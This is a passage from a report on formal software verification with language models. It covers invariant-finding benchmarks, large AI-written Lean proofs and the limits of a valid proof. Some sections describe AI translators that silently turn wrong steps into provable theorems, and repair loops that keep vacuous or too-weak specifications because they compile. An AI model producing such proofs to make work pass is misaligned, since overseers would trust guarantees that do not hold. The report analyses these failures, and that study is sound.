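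Refinement may never terminate. Consider a program that sets x and y to 0, raises both by 1 any number of times, and then lowers both by 1 until x is 0, at which point y is also 0. To prove this, a refinement procedure may add flags for x = 1 and y = 1, then for x = 2 and y = 2, and so on, but each pair covers only one more run length. The single flag x = y would prove the result for all run lengths. Practical tools use heuristics to look for such general facts, and the heuristics sometimes pick the wrong ones.

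### The part that takes invention

In Verus, or in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the invariant and the measure appear as annotations in the code. The tool then automatically cuts the program at its loops, generates the proof obligations and sends them to a solver. In a proof assistant, somebody also has to supply the lemmas and many of the intermediate steps.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of competitive-programming problems in Rust, gives an example that uses two binary searches to find the first and last positions of a target number in a sorted array. The first search keeps two positions, lo and hi. Its invariant is that every element before lo is smaller than the target and every element from hi onwards is at least as large. If the middle element is smaller than the target, so is everything before it, and lo moves just past it.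 Otherwise hi moves down to it. When lo and hi meet, the first occurrence of the target, if any, must be at that position. The measure is hi − lo, which shrinks on every pass. The code computes the midpoint as lo + (hi − lo)/2, which avoids the overflow in Bentley's textbook version.

Finding facts like these is a good job for a language model, because the verifier rejects any suggestion that fails one of the obligations.

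*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) describes an invariant that Claude Opus 5.5 found for a program that reverses the digits of a number. The loop repeatedly takes the last digit of `cur` and appends it to `res`. For 1234, the pair (cur, res) goes through (123, 4), (12, 43) and (1, 432) to (0, 4321). The invariant is that continuing from the current pair according to the specification always gives the expected answer. This avoids the awkward formulas needed to describe `res` directly as the reversal of the digits removed so far.

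That condition is easy to preserve because each pass of the loop matches one step of the specification. When `cur` reaches 0, no steps remain, so `res` must be the expected answer. Opus 5.5's proof also needed both variables to be non-negative. The model wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in roughly two minutes. The benchmark's own proof uses nearly the same invariant, although the agent did not have access to that proof.

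### How often language models succeed

DafnyBench (2024) contains 782 Dafny programs with the invariants and other verifier hints removed. A language model has to put back enough of them for the proof to succeed. The best model in the original study did this for about 68% of the programs, and the best in a 2025 study did it for about 89%.

VeriContest, published in May 2026, is harder. Its programs use techniques such as dynamic programming, and the longest reference proof has 1,769 lines. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models tested, wrote correct code for 92.18% of the problems. Given the code and the specification, it completed the proof for only 13.95%. In a revised edition with slightly different problems, the figures are 97.51% for code and 13.82% for proofs.

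By October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues had proofs for all 1,007 problems in the version they used. Their tool, Rust-Prover, translates the Rust program and its specification into Lean and turns the specification into one or more theorems. Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, with three agents working in parallel. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. The hardest problems cost about three times as much per proof as the easiest.

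The model, the number of attempts, and the proof system all changed between May and October. In May, GPT-5.5 had to produce a complete proof in a single answer. In October, Opus 5.5 could run Lean any number of times, read the errors, and submit up to 40 versions for an official check. It needed 1.46 submissions on average, and Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, but Opus 5.5 had usually done most of its revising in its own Lean runs before that check.

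The attempts clearly matter. Xie and colleagues built most of their reference proofs with an agent based on an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which repaired its proofs using errors from Verus and got help from experts when it was stuck. So the 14% is weak evidence of what models could already do in May when they could use a verifier.

The choice of model also matters, because some models proved nothing with the same tools and budgets as the others. Serbanuta and colleagues tested nine models on ten of the theorems, at five levels of reasoning effort. Five of the nine models are shown here.

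| Model | Proved at lowest setting | Proved at highest setting | Cost per proved theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $1.20–$3.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.39–$0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.44–$1.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | $0.17–$0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | no proofs |

Ten theorems is a small sample, but the difference between the two versions of Haiku is hard to explain by chance. For most current models, a higher setting mainly raised the cost. In a second run of the whole benchmark, Luna tried each theorem first, and Opus 5.5 then tried the 179 that Luna failed to prove. This run also proved every theorem, at a recorded cost of $643.

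Lean probably contributed least. Serbanuta and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 on the benchmark's own Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it failed on only one. Lean does help when a proof attempt fails, because it shows the exact statement that remains to be proved, whereas an SMT solver that times out returns little to work with.

A score of 100% doesn't mean current models can prove any short program correct. Xie and colleagues left out problems that need floating-point numbers or priority queues. They also discarded problems that their agent and an expert could not verify within about 40 minutes, so nearly every remaining problem was known to have a proof somebody could find quickly. The October proofs are also about Lean translations of the programs, not the Rust originals. The translations agreed with the originals on all 19,555 test cases that Serbanuta and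 colleagues ran, but those cases came from only 105 of the problems.

The models were also given the specification. When GPT-5.5 had to write it from the problem description, it succeeded on 48% of the problems in May, and it succeeded at specification, code and proof together on about 5%. Experts also find specifications difficult to write. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a similar benchmark for Lean, and judged 80 of its 161 reference specifications arguably wrong.

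### A compression library in Lean

Zlib is a widely used compression library written in C. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), chief architect of the Lean proof assistant, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib to Lean and that the Lean version, lean-zip, passed zlib's test suite. According to de Moura, the AI also proved that decompressing compressed data returns exactly the original, for any compression level and any data of fewer than 1,024³ bytes (about 1.07 billion).

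This is the same property as for the run-length encoder above, but the algorithm is far more complicated. It replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones and gives common symbols shorter codes. In this report's terminology, the theorem is a bounded proof because it limits the input size, and it does not apply to a two-gigabyte file. But there are more possible inputs below the limit than any computer could try, so the proof still has to cover them all at once.

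A pair of functions that copied the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't show that lean-zip makes files smaller or that other programs can read the compressed files. Lean-zip's test suite and further proofs about the compression format help show both. The theorem also doesn't apply to the C library, which hasn't changed.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. A Claude agent, which had no access to the theorems, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of random or mutated inputs and watches for crashes. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is impressive for software that reads untrusted files.

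It did find two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which nothing had been proved. This code uses the file size given in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte archive with a stated file size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To reserve memory for n bytes, the runtime computes 24 + n in 64 bits. If n is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wraps around to a small number, so the program reserves a tiny buffer and then writes past its end.

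### From fuzz tests to proofs

Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzzers on open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a small piece of code that takes an arbitrary string of bytes and passes it to the library, for example to be read as an XML document. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 such libraries.

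*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes proofs, covering 239 entry points, that the program exits normally on every input below 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A fuzzer would test only a random sample of those inputs. Because the fuzz tests already existed, nobody had to write a separate specification for each library, which removes one of the main obstacles to verifying old code. But the property is weak, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it.

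Even if inputs are limited to less than 64 MB, the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, and a loop that reads one may run tens of millions of times. Unrolling the loops, as CBMC does, is infeasible at that size, so the proofs still need invariants.

A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts Claude's proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq in total, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, which is about 33 lines per instruction. The HOL Light proof of Amazon's routine for modular inverses, described in an earlier section, takes just over two lines per instruction and establishes a stronger property, that the result is correct. Line counts in different proof assistants are only roughly comparable, but the gap suggests that Claude's proofs contain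 a lot of repetition. Rocq checks the proofs and no person has to read them, so the repetition matters mainly because it adds to the resources needed to produce and check them.

Proving facts about compiled code means that the library needs no rewriting and a compiler error cannot invalidate the result. But these proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few desktop computers or servers use. Compiling the library for an Intel or ARM processor produces different instructions, which the proofs do not cover. According to OpenNET, the proofs also leave out errors from several threads running at once, libraries linked while the program runs, and faulty hardware.

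If a program can crash, an attempt to prove that it can't must fail, and the failed attempt often leads to the bug. According to OpenNET, the project found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. The change log in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* credits Theorem with finding another, which let one function write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer in every version from 1.2.8 to 1.3.2.

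The zlib bug occurs only if a program first reads a header with an invalid window size and then calls one of two particular functions. A proof about an entry point that never makes those calls in that order would be valid but would miss the bug. The 239 results cover 239 ways of using the libraries, and an application may use them differently.

For one library, the project proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. A program that returned wrong data without crashing would not conform.

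### Code that a language model wrote

People wrote most of those libraries, so the proofs are evidence of what Claude can verify, and only indirect evidence of how well machine-written code can be verified. The same project included one large program that Claude wrote itself, an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python. Claude used Verus to prove that the interpreter conforms to a formal description of how Python programs behave.

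To check whether the description matches real Python, the project generated more than 1.7 million random programs and ran each one in both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard implementation. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and the other 850 or so programs turned out to be known edge cases. Random programs are unlikely to exercise every unusual combination of features, so this check, like other testing, could have missed some differences.

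In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Opus 5.5 copy CPython's own functions into Lean line by line, including the wraparound of C's unsigned integers. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed a review by a second agent, and the work had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which concern crashes or corrupted memory. The proofs apply to the Lean copies, and only the tests provide evidence that those copies match the C code.

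Language models wrote all the code of Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library announced on 28 November and written in assembly for six processor families. For each routine, a Lean proof shows that the instructions compute what the algorithm's specification requires and that their timing does not depend on secrets. The makers can therefore let the models optimise the code as aggressively as they like. The approach suits cryptography particularly well because published standards already define what each algorithm must compute.

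### How far the automation reaches

In June 2026, slides from Lean (2026) still stated that generating proof obligations inside a proof assistant "has not scaled so far". The large proofs produced that autumn show that language models can now overcome this scaling problem for at least some real programs, though only by writing proofs longer than any person would write.

The restriction to RISC-V is also disappearing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. The x86 instruction set is considerably harder to model than RISC-V. The proof covers everything the process executes, including the standard C library. The project used language models, with guidance from human experts.

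As of the spring, people still contributed ideas when a proof needed a new strategy. De Moura describes how Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker checks that a program doesn't misuse references to its data. The work took 27 working days and 39,000 lines of Lean; without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months. Claude needed Sergey's help with some of the central lemmas, such as those about function calls. Models have improved since then, and the VeriContest results suggest that they now find the invariants of ordinary short programs with little trouble.

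Nobody has yet automated the writing of specifications to the same degree as proofs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the security of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messenger, on ARM processors. They proved properties much stronger than the absence of crashes. One is forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. Autonomous agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs, which Lean's kernel checked. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, and a person guided the agent in writing the specifications. Lean can accept the proofs even if one of those 26,000 lines is wrong.

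## What a valid proof does not guarantee

A proof checker tests only whether a proof establishes a given statement. A valid proof supports the intended claim about the running program only if everything else the claim relies on, called the trusted base, is correct. The trusted base includes the specification, the checker, and the model of the program and its surroundings. Errors have occurred in each of these in practice.

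### A valid proof of a false conclusion

If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 9 · 5 = 45. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, changed the 45 to 51 and gave the faulty step to Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Its translation amounts to this:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) :
    3 ^ (x + 2) = 51
```

The theorem has a valid proof because Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the assumption that 3^x = 5, since the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. There can therefore be no counterexample, so the theorem is vacuously true, and Lean would also accept 52 or 1,000 in place of 51. When the step contained the correct value, 45, Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number (x is about 1.46).

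Cornish and colleagues use the term "silent correction" for a translation that turns an invalid step into a provable theorem. They tested eight systems on 12,784 reasoning steps and a corrupted version of each. All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 made far fewer. A likely cause is that the training of specialised translators favours statements that have proofs, which is harmful when the purpose is to find out whether a step is wrong.

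### Specifications that require too little

In code, the equivalent of Kimina's mistake is a precondition that no input satisfies. This seems to be rare. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted, with contracts written by language models, mostly older models. Only 104 had an impossible precondition or a postcondition that is always true.

Incomplete contracts are far more common. One function in the study should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. Its contract requires the result to have the minimum length but doesn't require it to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], a function that returned [9] would satisfy the contract. Concrete test cases exposed a fault in 23.6% of the accepted contracts, and only 42.3% passed all of Wang and colleagues' checks.

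Sometimes there is hardly any specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt a published system that generates Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved, for example, that they terminate and don't read outside an array, but not that their answers are right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. Most of the programs were correct, judging by HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed, but most of the proofs did not show this. The postconditions were probably missing because the prompt's worked example had none either.

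VCG, a system from Vempaty and colleagues, rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. This can happen when the specification is too weak. They give the example of a specification for "maximum" that accepts any non-negative number, so a program may return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. They did not diagnose the individual failures, and some may come from the translation from Dafny to Rust or from faulty tests.

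Stating what a program should do can be harder for a language model than writing the program. In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote Verus specifications for 581 competitive-programming problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8%, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Agarwal and colleagues also checked GPT-5.3-Codex's attempts to solve 187 of the problems it had specified incorrectly in Verus, and found that it had solved 153 of them in Python.

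### Why repair loops favour weak statements

A statement that is too strong is usually caught because nobody can prove it. For example, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) states Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers a, b and c, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. When a statement is too weak, the proof goes through without any warning. A loop that revises the statement until the checker accepts a proof therefore removes statements that are too strong but keeps those that are too weak.

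The need to compile can by itself lead a system to change the statement it is translating. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. When a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the dimensions no longer matched and the statement did not compile, so the system added the missing transpose, which removed the student's error from the translation. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones.

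*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with an agent based on GPT-5.2 that translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Of the 227 translations, 87.2% compiled, but two judge models accepted only 57.7% as faithful. The judges rejected 67 translations that compiled, and human reviewers agreed with 54 of those rejections. Access to Lean's error messages raised the compile rate by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points came from translations that the judges rejected.

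One of the confirmed errors concerns a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses. In the textbook, it follows that the set contains the identity matrix. But Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions without containing the identity, so the translated theorem is false. The translation looks almost exactly like the textbook's text, and one of the three reviewers gave it full marks.

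Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the textbook items on the first attempt, without tools. The judge rejected 54 of the compiled statements, but two language models reviewed those 54 and found real errors in only four. Nobody reviewed the statements the judge accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, translating a clear mathematical statement is no longer the main difficulty, though program requirements are seldom as clear as a textbook theorem.

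Sometimes the formal statement is sound but isn't the one readers have in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the results. According to Xena, in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. If so, Lean's acceptance of the formal proof is no evidence for the written one. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a general method, but a correct translation of a particular text may still be possible.

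### What the remedies catch

Breaking a program on purpose can expose a gap in its specification. If the verifier still accepts `abs` with its body replaced by `return 7`, the specification lacks a condition. The 42 faulty kernels that LARK rejected served the same purpose. However, a rejection doesn't guarantee that the specification excludes the fault, because the proof may have failed only because the old loop invariants no longer fit the altered code. It is safer to check directly that the postcondition excludes a specific wrong output.

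The wrong outputs used to test a specification should resemble real mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from Codeforces, a competition site where participants try to break each other's programs with difficult inputs. 77% of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed when the tests included only valid inputs and correct answers. Adding invalid inputs and wrong answers reduced this to 58%.

Wang and colleagues changed good contracts in a known direction to measure which errors such tests detect. They kept only the changes that left the program provable.

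| Change to the contract | Variants | Detected by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes valid inputs | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition admits invalid inputs | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition allows wrong outputs | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition is stricter than necessary | 72 | 0 |

The third row matters more than the last, because about one in five weakened postconditions went undetected. In the last row, the program satisfies the stricter condition, so its correct outputs can't reveal the change. Such a contract would wrongly reject some other programs, but it doesn't certify a bad one.

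A proof that a contract is equivalent to a trusted reference covers every input. Of the 4,749 accepted contracts that passed all their available tests, Verus could prove 63% equivalent to the reference. The others aren't necessarily wrong, since Verus may have failed to find a proof or the reference may be defective. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and found probable defects in 36. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 contracts that had disagreed with it were equivalent to the repaired version.

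Ordinary tests of the finished program are still worth running. They exposed the 353 failures among VCG's verified programs, and they can reveal compiler or runtime faults that no check of the specification will find. They can't detect a weak specification when the code happens to be correct, as it was in most of the HumanEval programs that had no postcondition.

None of these checks can establish what the customer wanted, so somebody has to read the specification. That is usually less work than reading the code and the proof, but people miss things. On the rejected translations in *Beyond Compilation*, any two human reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. Some statements are also very long. Xena describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked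 the definitions for the sporadic groups. A language model can help read a specification but can't yet replace a human reader. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 specifications that a concrete test had shown to be wrong.

### When the checker is wrong

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted even though it was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of certain data type definitions, which a proof could exploit to establish any statement, including a contradiction. Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix one hour later and released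 a corrected version the same day (Lean, 2026).

Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad definition, but Kumar's proof used code that sends definitions directly to the kernel. People writing normal proofs were therefore unlikely to hit the bug. However, a language model can write such code, so a checker of untrusted proofs must reject bad definitions sent this way.

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. The copy of nanoda was a week old and had a bug, unrelated to Lean's, that its developers had just fixed. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, both would accept only one in a million, provided their errors were accidental and independent. But somebody looking for a false proof can combine a bug in each checker, as this proof did.

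Two days after the fix, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. This was a fair challenge to the practice of checking everything twice. Soon afterwards, an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reported on 1 August that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore does help, provided it is up to date.

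A proof about the checker itself gives further assurance. In October, de Moura announced four additional kernels in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, meaning that it can never accept a proof of a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that a form of set theory is consistent. Con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. For both versions to accept a false proof, two unrelated compilers or runtimes would need matching faults. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. He adds that he has not seen an AI agent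 try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

A bug in the software around the kernel can also make an invalid proof look checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof beside the blue marks that Lean displays for a checked theorem. The bug was in the code that extracts substrings, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

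Very large proofs are also hard to double-check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines. The Xena article reports that attempts to compile it ran out of memory until Anthropic lent the writer a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of RAM. Another Lean project exceeds 50 million lines. According to de Moura, the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects this large.

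Adding more proof checkers will not catch a wrong statement. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. So 3 + 3 − 20 is 0, and a condition that seems to require two primes to add up to 20 accepts 3 and 3. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because it was valid for the statement as written.

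### Behaviour that the model leaves out

The function below correctly decides whether two passwords of the same length are equal.

```python
def same(secret, guess):
    for a, b in zip(secret, guess):
        if a != b:
            return False
    return True
```

A function that checks a guess against a secret one byte at a time, and stops at the first mismatch, returns sooner when an early byte is wrong. An attacker who can measure the difference can find a random 16-byte secret one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 3.4 × 10³⁸. A valid proof that the function returns the right answer doesn't prevent this, because the model doesn't include time. The property can be extended to cover timing, as in the proofs of Amazon's cryptographic routines. Those proofs typically show that secrets don't affect which instructions run or which memory addresses they use,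 and assume that the time the processor takes to run each instruction doesn't depend on the secrets either.

A proof about one call running alone may not hold when calls run concurrently. Suppose a shop's function sells an item only if the stock is at least 1, and somebody proves that it never makes the stock negative. If two requests run at once, both may read a stock of 1 before either reduces it, and the shop sells the same item twice. To cover concurrent calls, the model must include the different orders in which their steps can run, or the program must use a lock and the proof must show that every access to the stock uses it.

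External services are harder to model because their owners can change them. The order controller's model assumes that the bank either accepts or declines a card. A real bank can also charge the card and then lose the connection before it replies. If the programmer treats the missing reply as a refusal, the controller tries again and the customer pays twice. The property that the shop never ships an unpaid order still holds. To catch the double charge, someone has to think to let the modeled bank charge without replying and to limit the total charge in the specification.

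Most formal models also assume that memory keeps what the program stored there. Cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit, and on some chips attackers can flip bits deliberately with Rowhammer, which reads one row of memory so often that neighbouring rows change. A proof that assumes reliable memory doesn't protect against these errors, though error-correcting memory reduces the risk.

Assumptions at the boundary of a verified component are a known source of bugs. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Most were in the unverified code that connects the systems to the network and the disk, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. The bugs in lean-zip were also outside the verified code.

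### The dispute over reach

Martin Kleppmann, a distributed systems researcher, predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that language models would make proofs cheap enough for ordinary software, and that the code these models generate would increase the need for proofs. He expected writing specifications to become the difficult part.

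His forecast about cost has held up well, as the VeriContest proofs show. There is less evidence of wide adoption, since much of the large-scale work so far comes from AI companies, verification specialists and cryptographers.

In a 2024 essay on AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that verification can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, so applying it to a laboratory or a human body requires an accurate model of that system and accurate measurements of its current state. Neither is available for the most serious threats. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a related argument against relying on proofs for AI safety and extends it to the weights of trained models.

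A neural network's weights are fixed numbers, and for many common designs a solver can in principle decide whether an image keeps its label when no pixel changes by more than 1%. But in the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of units, which makes the largest networks impractical to verify. And most of what people want from a language model, such as that it never deceives its user, has no formal statement for a solver to check.

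Kleppmann is thus largely discussing a different question from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. For a machine that synthesises DNA, one could try to prove that the software never prints a sequence without a valid signature from a screening service. Kleppmann's forecast applies to this claim because it is about code. Dickson's objection applies to the claims that no signed sequence can be used to cause harm, which depends on biology, and that nobody will open the case and replace the controller, which depends on locks and people. Dickson is arguing directly against people such as Omohundro and Tegmark, who hope to extend proofs to physical devices.

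Dickson also doubted that AI would help much with such models in time. The large proofs of 2026 don't settle this, because they made proving easier but didn't make it easier to measure or model the physical world.

People disagree about how much verified software would reduce the danger from advanced AI. If the main danger is that AI breaks into computers, making proofs easier to produce would make the world considerably safer, because verified software removes many of the ways in. But software can meet its specification and still not stop a model from persuading people to do harmful things or misusing access that somebody gave it, and these may be the main danger instead.

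## Writing code in forms that can be verified

Programmers can often write the same program in several ways, some much easier to prove correct than others. They can ask a language model for the easier forms, though each has drawbacks: functions whose results depend only on their arguments, loops and inputs with fixed limits, decisions kept separate from data, or a language without the features that make proofs difficult.

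### A payment service in four parts

Suppose a company takes card payments for shops. For each payment, it calculates its fee, asks a bank to charge the customer's card, and records what it owes the shop. If one long function did all of this, even a proof about the fee would have to deal with the bank's replies. Splitting the code into four parts avoids that.

The fee is 2.9% of the payment, rounded to the nearest cent, plus 30 cents. In Java, with amounts in cents:

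```java
int fee(int amount) {
    return (amount * 29 + 500) / 1000 + 30;
}
```

This function is pure, meaning that its result depends only on its argument and it changes nothing else. The fee should never exceed the payment, but an SMT solver finds that a 30-cent payment incurs a 31-cent fee. The arithmetic also overflows for payments above $740,511.43. If the service accepts only payments from 50 cents to $100,000, the solver can prove that the fee never exceeds the payment and is within half a cent of the exact figure.

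The company lost its largest customers because of the limits. Purity also has a drawback, because a pure `fee` can't query a database for a rate that changes every month. Other code has to fetch the rate and pass it in, and `fee`'s proof doesn't cover that code.

The second part decides what happens next:

```python
def step(phase, event):
    match phase, event:
        case "new", "pay":
            return "waiting", "charge"
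        case "waiting", "timeout":
            return "waiting", "charge"
        case "waiting", "approved":
            return "paid", "record"
        case "waiting", "declined":
            return "declined", None
    return phase, None
```

The function takes the current phase and an event, and returns the next phase and a command for other code to carry out. It doesn't handle amounts or names, so four phases and four events give 16 cases. A model checker can show, for runs of any length, that the state machine gives the "record" command at most once and only after an approval. After a timeout, the machine repeats the request with the same key, a number that identifies the payment, so the bank can recognise the repetition.

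The third part is a log with no size limit:

```python
def record(log, total, key, cents):
    if any(k == key for k, _ in log):
        return log, total
    return log + [(key, cents)], total + cents
```

The proof is by induction. An empty log has total 0. Each call either changes nothing or adds the same number of cents to the log and to the total, so the total always equals the sum of the entries.

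The company can't see the bank's code, so it can only write down what it relies on: the bank charges at most once per key, replies "approved" only if it has charged the right amount, and replies "declined" only if it hasn't charged and never will.

| Part | Method | Guarantee | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee formula | SMT solver over 32-bit integers | Correct fee from 50 cents to $100,000 | Callers respect the limits; the shops agreed to this formula |
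| Order machine | Model checker | At most one "record" command, only after approval | Other code reports events correctly and carries out the commands |
| Transaction log | Induction | The total equals the sum of the entries, at any length | Updates happen one at a time; the disk keeps the data |
| Bank | Tests and monitoring | None that covers every case | One charge per key; correct replies |

### What must still be proved about the whole

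The shops care whether the total owed to them matches the money the bank has collected, less fees. The guarantees in the table don't imply that it does. On a $100.00 payment the fee is $3.20, so the log should receive $96.80. If the connecting code passes $100.00 to `record`, every proof remains valid and the company owes the shop $3.20 too much.

The missing proof needs an invariant that links the parts. For each payment:

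- If it is new, the bank hasn't charged it and the log has no entry for it.
- If it is waiting, the bank has charged it at most once, and the log has an entry only if the bank has charged it.
- If it is paid, the bank has charged it once and the log has one entry.
- If it is declined, the bank hasn't charged it, never will, and the log has no entry.

Every entry must also equal the payment minus `fee` of that payment. When no payment is waiting, the two sets of books then agree.

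The connecting code must preserve this invariant at every step, even if it crashes between steps. It must store the phase "waiting" before it asks the bank to charge a card. Otherwise, a crash could leave a payment marked "new" after the bank has charged it. When the bank approves a payment, the code must write the log entry before it stores "paid", or a crash could lose the entry permanently. If the code crashes between those two writes, the service later asks the bank again, gets another approval, and `record` ignores the duplicate. Separate payments share only the log, so a proof about one payment extends to any number of them. Proving that every payment eventually leaves "waiting" also requires assuming that the bank eventually answers.

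Language models have done poorly at such linking work. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on writing Dafny specifications for 300 programs of two to five interacting functions. Their output was syntactically correct 99% of the time but verified only 7% of the time. The benchmark dates from September 2025, so current models would probably do better.

### When the assumptions about the bank are wrong

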